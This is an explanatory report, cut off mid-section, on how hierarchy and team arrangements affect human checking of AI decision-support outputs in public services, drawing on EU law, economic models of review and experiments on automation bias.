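# Human oversight of AI decision support in public-sector teams and the effect of hierarchy

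## Who checks an AI system's output in a public-service team

Public bodies use AI systems to advise on decisions about people, such as which benefit claims to review or which reports of child abuse to investigate. They usually promise that a person will make the final decision. For example, in 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a machine-learning model that selects which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. A spokesperson said that staff would always decide the cases the model selected, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

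That member of staff rarely works alone. Public offices have ranks, approval rules and supervisors, which determine who sees an output, who may reject it and who is responsible for a mistake. These arrangements could make staff more or less likely to catch an error.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, using data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person got. Client advisors had the authority to change it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. In some offices, local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated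 Decision-Making* (2025).

If the algorithm put a jobseeker in the wrong category, the advisor who dealt with the jobseeker had the formal power to act, but a manager could make it unwise to use that power. The manager had the rank to act but no obvious reason to open the file. The higher authorities appear in the account mainly as a concern for managers. It is entirely possible that nobody checked the output, even though there was a person at every step. The EDPS does not count how often this happened, so the case illustrates one way oversight can fail but not how common that failure was.

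### The terms

A decision-support system gives a score, flag or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. The output is often a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a later event, such as a child's removal from home. Sometimes the output is also the default, the decision that takes effect unless someone with the power to change it does so. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation or default. The EDPS warns that the word "support" can be too reassuring. If people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automated, and the EDPS wants organisations to presume this wherever staff rely heavily on a system.

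Human oversight is a person's duty and power to examine a system's output and to depart from it or stop it. The Polish advisors had this duty, but some of them lost the power. Checking is narrower and means comparing an output with other evidence about the case before relying on it, for instance by reading the file or ringing the school. Signing off an output does not count as checking, because a signature shows only that someone had the opportunity to check.

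Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output. For example, a social worker might close a report of suspected maltreatment because the system gave it a low risk score, although the caller described fresh injuries. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Software meant to flag families with earlier reports might miss one because of a misspelled surname, and the social worker, seeing no flag, does not search for earlier reports. Errors of commission are easier to study because the file shows the wrong recommendation and that someone accepted it. An omission leaves no such record, so researchers can find it only by reviewing the case.

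Experience does not seem to protect people from errors of commission. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, and radiologists at every level of experience were susceptible. This is a concern for any office that relies on its most senior person to catch errors, though experience is not the same as rank and the radiologists were reading scans rather than managing a team.

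The authority gradient is the difference in rank or standing between team members, which can make juniors reluctant to challenge seniors. It could easily compound automation bias, which arises between a person and a machine. A junior who doubts a score that the team leader has already accepted has to contradict both the leader and the score. This is an inference from the definitions, and it needs evidence from studies that vary rank and AI advice together. There are few such studies.

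### Three ways to arrange the people

"A team reviews the output" can describe very different procedures. Suppose a report of suspected maltreatment gets a low risk score, but a note deep in the file suggests that the score is wrong.

In a deliberating team, several people discuss the case and reach one decision. Anyone who has read the note can bring it up, so the team has several chances to catch the error. But the person who notices the error also has to speak, and the others have to listen. If the manager opens the meeting by agreeing with the score, the note may never come up.

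In serial review, one person decides and another, usually senior, reviews or approves the decision afterwards. The reviewer sees both the AI system's score and a colleague's decision to accept it, which looks like a second piece of evidence even if the colleague never opened the file. Each can reasonably assume that the other checked it.

The EDPS recommends a second reader, which it calls the "four-eyes principle". The two people can review the case one after the other, or in parallel without knowing each other's answer. Parallel review keeps the first judgement from influencing the second. In the EDPS's view, sequential review suits work where there is time for reflection, and it makes clear who is responsible for what. The recommendation rests on a general argument for redundancy, that a second person catches occasional slips and dilutes one person's biases. It is unclear how well this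 argument applies when both people see the same persuasive score, since the score may mislead them in the same direction.

Some offices have a rule that only a senior person may override the system. A frontline worker can accept a low score alone, but rejecting it requires a conversation with the boss and probably a written reason. The extra effort pushes decisions towards acceptance, even if the boss puts no pressure on staff. The EDPS notes that staff may already hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to be right. A permission rule gives them another reason to hold back. However, it also lets a competent senior stop a junior from rejecting good advice on a hunch. Whether the rule helps on balance depends on how many bad overrides it prevents and how many good ones it discourages.

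Offices mix these arrangements. For example, a team may discuss a case and then send its decision to a superior for approval. Evidence that discussion helps therefore does not show that approval helps, and studies of either should describe who saw what, in which order, and who could reject the decision.

### The missing team in "human in the loop"

Most writing on oversight uses the phrase "human in the loop" for a person within an automated process who can step in at the critical moment. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2022), in *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, object that this describes a single decision-maker. Hierarchical teams often make the high-stakes decisions in education, benefits and child welfare, and theory had not yet fully addressed how such teams engage with a system that supports or makes their decisions. A lone decision-maker who spots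 an error can act on it, but in a team one person may know the family, another may understand the score, and a third may have the power to override it.

In this position paper, Morgan and colleagues identify a gap and sketch future research. The paper gives a reason to study teams but does not measure how they behave. Morgan later turned to clinical teams.

More recent theory takes hierarchy into account. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as something that often works within distributed organisational structures. They add that spreading it across people, hierarchical layers and organisations may often be a key requirement for making it effective. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. Frontline radiologists review the tool's flags, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety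 officer monitors whether the tool's performance drifts over time. The hospital has to provide channels for passing concerns between them. However, Gaube and colleagues also say that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

Policymakers have written oversight policies without that understanding. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in US criminal justice and child welfare. The policies appeal to values such as rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances them. When they cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to raise concerns, especially about over-reliance. Green finds that the vast majority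 of the research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight that the policies call for.

His second criticism is that if oversight does not work, requiring it gives agencies and vendors a false sense of security and lets them shift accountability for harm onto lower-level operators.

Green defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. A poor record for that kind of oversight does not prove that a well-run team would do as badly, but it is a good reason to put the burden of proof on agencies. Green would require them to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Under that rule, an agency that promises a supervisor's sign-off would have to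 show that sign-offs catch errors.

Vague instructions are a problem with chatbots as well as older scoring tools. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, found that many guidelines on chatbots in government include instructions to check outputs, often without specifying how.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is more specific than most of the policies Green criticised. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, including tools for judging who qualifies for public benefits. The opening paragraph of *Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The systems must also be provided to users in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to stay aware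 of the tendency to over-rely on outputs (which the article calls automation bias), and to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. The awareness requirement is modest, since a person who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong score.

Article 14 specifies how many people must check an output in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Countersigning a colleague's verification would not be enough. EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, all obvious uses for such systems, where it considers two verifiers disproportionate. The rule also does not address rank. A sergeant and a constable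 could be the two verifiers, and the requirement to verify separately would be the only safeguard for the constable's independent judgement.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). On a plain reading, a Polish manager who banned overrides would be taking away the authority that the employer must provide. A rule that only seniors may override looks compatible with the article, provided that the senior is the person assigned to oversee the system and can in practice examine the cases.

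None of these duties binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. Their starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a public authority uses a system that was on the market or in service before the duties start, and the system's design does not change significantly, the authority and the provider have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The regulation also softened the general duty to train staff. Employers must now take measures to support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, with particular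 attention to local public authorities, among others.

### What the organisation has to supply

The EDPS paper describes many of the practical things that "authority" and "support" involve. It starts from four conditions taken from earlier research: a means of intervening, the information needed to evaluate the output, the agency to override it, and intentions that fit the role. It then places most of the responsibility on the employer. Staff need enough time for each case and training that includes examples of the system's mistakes, since exposure to failures can reduce automation bias. They must be able to override the system without fearing open or tacit punishment. After an accident, the organisation should examine workloads and procedures before it blames the last person who handled the case.

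The EDPS treats the condition about intentions as partly a product of the workplace. Its best evidence is a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had spelled those interests out. These were business decisions, so the findings apply only loosely to a social services office, but they suggest that a boss can influence what an overseer does without being present.

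### What a study would have to measure

How often a team departs from an AI system's advice does not by itself show whether the team checks that advice. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system is usually right or that the officers have stopped checking its recommendations.

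A made-up example shows why. A system advises on 100 reports of suspected maltreatment. For each one a team must screen in (send the report for assessment or investigation) or screen out (close it), and 20 of the recommendations are wrong. Two teams each override 20 recommendations:

| | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 16 | 4 | 8 |
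| Team B | 4 | 16 | 32 |

Both teams have an override rate of 20%, but Team A has cut the errors from 20 to 8, while Team B has done worse than the system would have done alone. A study therefore needs to measure what share of the system's errors the team caught and how often it rejected correct advice. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish detecting errors from the more demanding standard of appropriate reliance, which means intervening on bad outputs while trusting good ones. Both measures depend on knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can plant errors, but in a working agency errors are much harder to identify, because no one may ever look again at a report that the team wrongly closed.

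A study of a team with ranks also has to count the concerns that people raised and nobody acted on. Suppose the junior members of Team B privately doubted 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, mentioned eight of them in the meeting, and saw the manager act on four. The record would show four errors caught, the same as for a team whose members noticed only four errors. That other team needs better information or more time, while Team B needs a manager who listens and juniors who speak up. To tell these teams apart, researchers have to collect each member's private judgement before the discussion, record what people say during it, and compare both with the final decision.

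## What theory predicts when several people check the same output

Long before public bodies used machine learning, economists studied when extra reviewers help, mostly by asking how firms and bureaucracies choose projects. Applying their models to people checking AI outputs is an inference, but the models help separate the effects of an approval rule from the effects of the people who follow it.

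### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging people who sometimes make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau screens every project and forwards the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, so a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other, so it needs only one approval.

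Suppose two reviewers each approve an item with probability f, independently. A hierarchy approves the item only if both reviewers approve it, which happens with probability f². A polyarchy rejects it only if both reject it, so it approves the item with probability 1 − (1 − f)². The difference is 2f(1 − f), which is positive whenever f is strictly between 0 and 1. A polyarchy therefore lets through more good items and more bad ones.

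Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of an AI system's correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 81% of the correct outputs and 16% of the wrong ones get through. If one approval is enough, the figures are 99% and 64%.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees, which can also vary how many members must agree. The table applies each rule to 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong.

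| Who must approve | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | Wrong outputs approved (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95 | 20 |
| Both of two reviewers | about 180 | 8 |
| Either of two reviewers | about 10 | 32 |
| At least two of three reviewers | about 27 | about 18 |

Requiring a second approval stops 12 more wrong outputs than a single reviewer would, but it also rejects about 85 more correct ones. Even before counting the second reviewer's time, the extra approval is worthwhile only if a wrong output does at least about seven times as much harm as a needless rejection. That may well be true when the wrong output would close a report about a child in danger, but it is less obvious when the output only selects benefit claims for a routine review.

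Sah and Stiglitz explain the choice by the items on which reviewers disagree. A hierarchy rejects all of these items and a polyarchy accepts them, so the better rule depends on whether they are worth accepting on average. In this example, the reviewers would disagree about 195 outputs, of which 171 would be correct. The three-person committee makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer but takes up to three times as much work. The calculation treats the committee as three separate votes, whereas a deliberating team talks before it decides.

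The outcome depends heavily on which decision needs the approvals. Sah and Stiglitz point out that, leaving aside coordination costs, a hierarchy where projects go ahead unless both levels veto them is equivalent to a polyarchy where one acceptance is enough. An office where a worker needs a senior's permission to override an AI system works this way, because the system's recommendation stands unless both people reject it.

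With the same invented reviewers, none of whom is timid or careless, 32 wrong outputs would stand under that permission rule, compared with 20 if the worker could override alone. The rule would also reduce the number of correct outputs that staff reject from 95 to about 10. Staff catch more of the system's errors when they need an extra signature to follow the system, but fewer when they need one to override it.

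### Reviewers who rely on each other

If both reviewers make their mistakes independently and work equally hard, the first catches 60% of the 50 wrong outputs and misses 20. The second then catches 60% of those 20, leaving eight.

It is hard to justify assuming that two reviewers miss errors independently when both see the same score and the same incomplete file. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are obvious from the file, and the other 20 show up only in a hospital record that neither reviewer can open. Each reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, but both catch the same 30 and miss the same 20.

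Reviewers' effort can also change. If the second reviewer opens only a quarter of the files, that reviewer catches three of the 20 remaining errors, so the office gains very little from paying for a second reviewer. If the first reviewer also relaxes because someone else will look at the case, and catches only 40% of the errors, then 30 reach the second reviewer. The pair misses about 25, more than the 20 that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

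The harm in this example comes from the first reviewer. A second reviewer who does nothing wastes a salary, but the number of missed errors stays at 20. An office that adds a layer of approval therefore needs to know how that layer affects the people below it.

Sah and Stiglitz found a reason for even perfectly conscientious reviewers to become less strict. When reviewers in their model can choose how good a project has to look before they accept it, those in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy. The lower bureau knows that the higher bureau will recheck its decisions, and the higher bureau knows that the lower one has already screened the projects. Lowering the bar can be sensible, because two strict reviewers in a row would reject many good projects. However, a hierarchy may then no longer reject more bad projects than a polyarchy does.

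Another reason is free-riding, where people put in less effort because they can benefit from someone else's. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) includes it in a model where several owners supervise one subordinate. Each owner does all the work of their own investigation but gets only a share of the benefit, and that work is wasted if another owner has already found the answer.

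By their formula, if an owner would learn the answer 60% of the time when supervising alone, adding a second owner who shares the benefit reduces this to 23% for each of them. The chance that at least one of them learns the answer is then 41%, so two supervisors do worse than one. This calculation assumes that the cost of investigating rises with the square of the effort and that the subordinate's behaviour stays the same. Reviewers in a public office do not own shares in the outcome, but they may share the credit for catching an error and the blame for missing it.

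A second reviewer may also skip the check because it does not seem worth the time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who weighs the time spent checking an AI system's draft against the time lost if an error escapes. In the paper's example, an error that is present takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with later if nobody finds it. Checking is worth the time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

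If 5% of drafts are wrong, the best policy in this model is to spend about nine minutes checking each one, which reduces the share of wrong drafts to 0.85%. Lijo does not include a second reviewer, but if we add one with the same costs, their best policy is not to check, because the remaining error rate is exactly at the threshold.

That is reasonable only if the first reviewer spent the nine minutes. A signature does not show this, and if the first reviewer also skipped the check, the error rate is still 5%. Lijo proves that underestimating the error rate never leads people to check more or let fewer errors through. He tested this on an AI reviewer of short financial briefs. When he told it that the drafting system made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with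 none when it knew the true error rate. The experiment involved no people, so it supports the logic of the model but does not show how a supervisor would behave.

### Copying earlier decisions

People may ignore their own evidence even when it is free to gather. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of theory about people who decide in sequence and can see what earlier people chose. An information cascade occurs when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence.

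In the simplest example, three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, each have to accept or reject something. Each has a private clue that is more likely to be right than wrong, and all the clues are equally reliable. They can see earlier decisions but not the clues behind them.

Ann follows her clue and accepts, so Bob can work out what her clue was. If his own clue also points to acceptance, he accepts. If it points to rejection, the two clues cancel out, and the model assumes that he follows his own and rejects. So when Carol sees that Ann and Bob both accepted, she knows that both their clues pointed to acceptance. Even if her own clue points to rejection, it is outnumbered two to one, and she accepts. Everyone after Carol faces the same choice and does the same, so a file with ten signatures would contain the evidence of only two people.

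If each clue is right 60% of the time, the group ends up in the correct cascade about 69% of the time, however many people join the queue. If everyone could see the earlier clues as well as the decisions, a large enough group would almost certainly reach the right answer.

In serial review, an AI system could easily take Ann's place, with a social worker as Bob and a supervisor as Carol. The supervisor is in a worse position than Carol if the social worker simply copied the AI's score, because the score and the social worker's decision are then one judgement. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the term "correlation neglect" for mistakenly treating information from a common source as independent, which here would lead the supervisor to count the score twice.

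Copying and free-riding also reinforce each other. If people in the three-person example have to pay for their clues, Bob never buys one, however cheap it is. A clue that contradicted Ann's decision would at most leave him undecided, so he may as well copy her. Everyone after him reasons the same way, so the whole group relies on Ann's clue. If Bob sees Ann's decision imperfectly, perhaps through a careless summary, he can end up less accurate than he would have been alone.

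However, cascades rest on so little evidence that a modest piece of new public information, such as a phone call from the child's school, can overturn them. In versions of the model where some people have better evidence than others, a person who breaks with the majority probably has strong evidence. A supervisor would therefore have good reason to listen to a social worker who disagrees with both the score and a colleague.

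### The superior who signs without knowing

The first section described a manager who has the rank to act on an error but no reason to open the file. In their theory of this problem, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who both try to find out which of several projects is best, and each may fail. An informed superior chooses the project she prefers. An uninformed superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could easily be worse. In that case the subordinate has real authority over the decision, although the superior keeps formal authority.

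Approving the proposal is rational for a superior who knows nothing about the case. Aghion and Tirole show that she investigates less when she supervises more people, because each extra subordinate competes for her attention. She also investigates less when she expects the subordinate to be well informed and to want the same outcome as she does. If the decision is urgent and she trusts the subordinate enough, her best choice may be to approve the proposal without checking it. A busy team leader with a legal deadline and an experienced social worker meets all of these conditions.

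In the model, more supervision can lead subordinates to investigate less, because they gain less from investigating when they expect the superior to overrule them. This is another reason the first reviewer may do less when the second becomes more active. But Aghion and Tirole note that closer monitoring improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what counts as bad conduct, such as stealing from the firm. Checking whether staff opened the file may therefore affect them differently from repeatedly overruling their judgements. Experiments on accountability can test whether people respond this way.

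With AI advice, real authority may move further down the chain. For example, a supervisor might approve a social worker's decision without reading the file, when the social worker has accepted the system's score without reading it either. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI decision support. It argues that a system can gain real authority by determining which options managers see and how it presents the trade-offs, even though the managers still sign the decision. This can happen without the career ambitions of the subordinate in the original model, as long as the system supplies information that nobody else has gathered.

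*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds two conditions for oversight to those the EDPS lists. A person who approves a recommendation must also be able to see the objections to it and ask for further checks. The framework concerns research teams, but these conditions apply just as well to a supervisor in a benefits office. A longer explanation of the score may not be enough if the supervisor cannot order another check.

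A subordinate who finds an error still has to tell the superior. In the running example, suppose a junior catches 60% of the 50 wrong outputs, which is 30. The junior reports 70% of those, or 21, and the senior, who does not check the files independently, accepts 70% of the warnings. The team corrects about 15 errors and misses about 35. A junior who could override the outputs without the senior's approval would miss 20. The calculation leaves out mistaken warnings, and the senior might make up for some of this loss by rejecting them.

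Aghion and Tirole give one explanation for the silence. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's may hold back information because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. For example, a worker with too many cases may want to close a report and so have little reason to mention a detail that would keep it open. When their aims are close, the superior's formal authority can encourage communication instead. The model leaves out embarrassment and fear of a bad reference, which are central to the authority gradient. The two 70% figures are invented, and real ones would have to come from studies of actual teams.

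### When a second reviewer helps

A second reviewer can still help even if sharing the task makes both reviewers less careful. Suppose one careful person working alone would catch 60% of errors. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent will together catch more than that as long as each catches more than about 37%.

A second reviewer is more likely to help if they know something the first does not. Aghion and Tirole found an exception to their pessimistic result about free-riding. If investigating takes little effort up to a certain point and a great deal after that, adding supervisors improves the chance that someone finds the answer, because each one does the easy part. This could describe a social worker who can quickly read the school file and a nurse who can quickly read the medical file. It is a poor description of two social workers reading the same summary.

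Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a group can learn more if some people decide without seeing what the others chose, because their decisions then reflect their own evidence. This supports the parallel review that the EDPS describes. Researchers call people who decide in isolation "sacrificial lambs", since they give up the benefit of learning from others. Two reviewers in an office need not give up much, because they can compare their answers before anyone acts.

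If the review has to be sequential, the first reviewer can pass on the evidence along with the verdict. In Sah and Stiglitz's main model, the higher bureau learns only that the lower bureau accepted a project. If it also knew what the lower bureau had observed, it could combine both observations, although writing up and reading the evidence would take time. But Bikhchandani and colleagues found that wrong cascades can persist when people share only some of their evidence.

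Making errors easier to find may help more than requiring another sign-off. In Lijo's model, when checking takes less effort, it is worth doing at lower error rates, so fewer errors are missed. For example, a system that links a risk score to the earlier reports behind it could save both reviewers from searching for them.

### The rules of a clinical team

The economic models reduce a team to an approval rule and a few probabilities. Real teams have many more rules, some of which staff learn only on the job. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) uses clinical oversight in the National Health Service (NHS) in England and Wales to show how these rules might affect the use of AI.

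The categories come from Elinor Ostrom, a scholar of institutions. Her "rules in use" are the dos and don'ts that people learn in practice, which may not be written down anywhere. There are seven kinds, including rules about who may enter a profession and what rewards or penalties people face. The rules about position, aggregation and information relate most closely to the models above.

Position rules determine what roles exist and what the people in them may do. Morgan and colleagues suggest that data scientists in senior positions could help clinicians question AI systems at team meetings. But they cite a 2022 report by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England which found that the NHS struggled to keep its digital specialists, partly because it put them on administrative and clerical pay grades. Few held senior positions. The person best able to explain why a score is wrong could therefore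 have very little status at the meeting.

Aggregation rules determine how many people take part and how their views become a decision. Every patient admitted to hospital has a named consultant, a senior doctor responsible for their care, even when several professions contribute to the treatment plan. Ostrom calls this kind of rule "nonsymmetric" because it treats participants differently according to their position. If a nurse and a junior doctor both doubt an AI recommendation, the result may still depend on whether the consultant shares their doubts. Morgan and colleagues also worry that deference to the system could lead a team to close off options before its members have revisited the reasons for the decision.

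Information rules determine what each person knows about the situation. Senior doctors often question juniors closely about their recommendations, so the juniors have to explain their reasoning and admit any uncertainty. However, the style of questioning can make juniors reluctant to challenge the senior's own decisions, and their progress also depends partly on how seniors assess them. The conversation could therefore expose a junior's mistake but not a senior's.

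Morgan and colleagues conclude that "team in the loop" describes this kind of oversight more accurately than "human in the loop". Their analysis draws mainly on published research and policy reports, with little direct evidence of how clinicians use AI systems. They identify rules that might matter but cannot estimate how large the effects are. They call for further empirical research and suggest that some of it should assess AI systems with whole teams, since testing one user at a time would miss the questioning and deference they describe.

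## Experiments comparing teams with individuals

In theory, the value of a second reviewer depends largely on how independently the two people work. Several experiments have compared teams with individuals, mostly without giving anyone a higher rank, so they help show the effect of adding people separately from the effect of hierarchy.

### Crews and an unreliable alarm

The most direct comparison comes from aviation psychology. *Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka from the 1990s, describes experiments in which students flew a very simplified aircraft on a computer screen. They steered with a joystick, watched a map for waypoints and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red. An automated aid announced these events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right. They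 could check the aid with a glance at another part of the screen.

Skitka first measured how the aid affected people working alone. Half of the 80 students had the aid. It failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Six other times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with about 84, because the aid was usually right.

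The next experiment added a second person to half the crews. Of its 144 students, 96 worked in pairs and 48 worked alone. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student was randomly chosen as the pilot, who steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped to monitor the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

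On average, one- and two-person crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick draw the same conclusion in the journal version of the study.

This result is only weak evidence against a small benefit from a second person, because scores varied so widely that an experiment of this size would reliably detect only a gap of about one error out of six. But independent monitoring should have produced a bigger gap than that. Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31% of them, so two such people watching independently would both miss fewer than 10%, or about 0.6 events. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that a second person works as an independent check.

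The multiplication problems may be part of the reason. They make the co-pilot reasonably comparable to a supervisor with their own caseload, but a second person with no other task might have caught more errors. The co-pilot also could not press the buttons, so correcting an error meant getting the pilot to act. The error counts do not distinguish co-pilots who noticed nothing from those who noticed something but failed to communicate it.

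In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a parallel experiment with professional pilots, conducted at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to Skitka, the simulation used only two-person crews, with no equivalent group of pilots flying alone. Automation bias persisted in those crews, but the experiment cannot show whether a lone pilot would have done worse. The finding that crews are as prone to automation bias as individuals rests on the experiment with students.

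### Telling people to verify

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises the crew research as background to its own experiment. It reports that crews and individuals were equally subject to automation bias, and that participants did better when they learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system. Both statements match the original research, but telling people to verify did not help by itself.

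Skitka gave the students one of three sets of instructions. One group was told that they could check the aid against the instruments, and another that they had to. The third group also had to verify every instruction from the aid, and was told that people tend to over-rely on such aids and taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

| Instructions | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
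|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the last group did significantly better than the others. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen beside every instruction from the aid, but this had no effect. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed. This is not very surprising, because a habit of verifying instructions doesn't help when the aid hasn't given one.

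Guidance that says only that staff must check all outputs is close to the version that failed. Explaining how the system goes wrong seems to work better. Kupfer and colleagues similarly found that people shortlisting job applicants with an AI system's help checked its recommendations more intensively if they had heard about possible system errors. Still, even the best-trained group in the flight simulator followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

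### Groups discussing a risk score

Most decisions about people are less clear than whether a gauge is in the red, and they leave more to discuss. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested groups on one such decision, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years.

The researchers recruited 326 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age, race, previous offences and the current charge. Participants also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to score the risk of reoffending. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom until their group agreed.

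Groups were no more accurate than individuals and understood the AI system no better. But they were more likely to follow its recommendations, whether right or wrong.

Groups can follow more wrong advice without becoming less accurate. Suppose, for example, that a system advises on 100 cases and gives correct advice on 60.

| | Correct advice followed (of 60) | Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | Right decisions (of 100) |
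|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Group | 54 | 10 | 64 |

Compared with an individual, the group gains six right decisions by accepting more good advice and loses six by accepting more bad advice, so the two are equally accurate. But the group catches only 10 of the system's errors, while the individual catches 16. An agency that brought in the group to catch errors would not notice this drop if it measured only accuracy.

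In the chat logs, people used the prediction as a reference point for their initial decisions and as a tiebreaker when the group was split, which suggests how the advice gained its influence. Using it as a tiebreaker is more worrying because, if one member's view already came from the prediction, the group counts the same evidence twice. The members may well still feel that they have had a proper debate and settled it impartially.

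Chiang and colleagues also found that groups with more varied styles of thinking relied on the AI system significantly less. They were no more accurate and no fairer, however, so there was no sign that they rejected the bad advice in particular. This analysis was exploratory, so it is better treated as a warning against seeing diversity as an easy fix than as an established result about its effects.

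Groups had some advantages over individuals. They were more confident when they overturned wrong advice. That confidence might make an office team more willing to defend an override to a manager, although the experiment did not include managers. Groups' decisions were also fairer by a criterion called accuracy equality, which requires decisions to be equally accurate for different groups of people, such as Black and white defendants. This test is limited because decisions could be 65% accurate for both races even if the mistakes kept defendants of one race in jail unnecessarily and released defendants of the other too readily.

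In a follow-up study, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues used a large language model, the technology behind modern chatbots, to argue against either the AI system's recommendation or the group's majority view. Some versions could take part in the conversation and others could not. The evidence suggested that arguing against the recommendation could help groups rely on the AI system more appropriately.

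Using a program as devil's advocate has some appeal for a team with ranks, because a program has no career to risk by raising an awkward objection. But a devil's advocate also objects to good advice. A team that hears an objection in every case could easily learn to ignore it, as the students ignored the word "Verify", and a test over a few cases would not reveal this.

The technology in both experiments is outdated. COMPAS is an old scoring tool, and the language models of 2024 are well behind current ones. How often groups followed the advice is therefore little evidence of how often they would follow a system that is usually right and can give reasons for its advice. Groups could use better systems even more to settle disagreements, since they would have more reason to trust them. This is a guess, and two experiments from 2026 bear on it only indirectly, because neither repeats the original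 comparison.

### Seeing the advice before or after discussion

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026), Natali, Marconi and colleagues used logic puzzles to compare team discussion before anyone sees the AI's output with discussion that starts from that output. Their participants were 46 master's students, of whom 22 worked alone and the rest in teams of four. The AI was a mock-up of a chatbot with scripted answers and explanations for 19 puzzles. Thirteen of the answers were right, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust.

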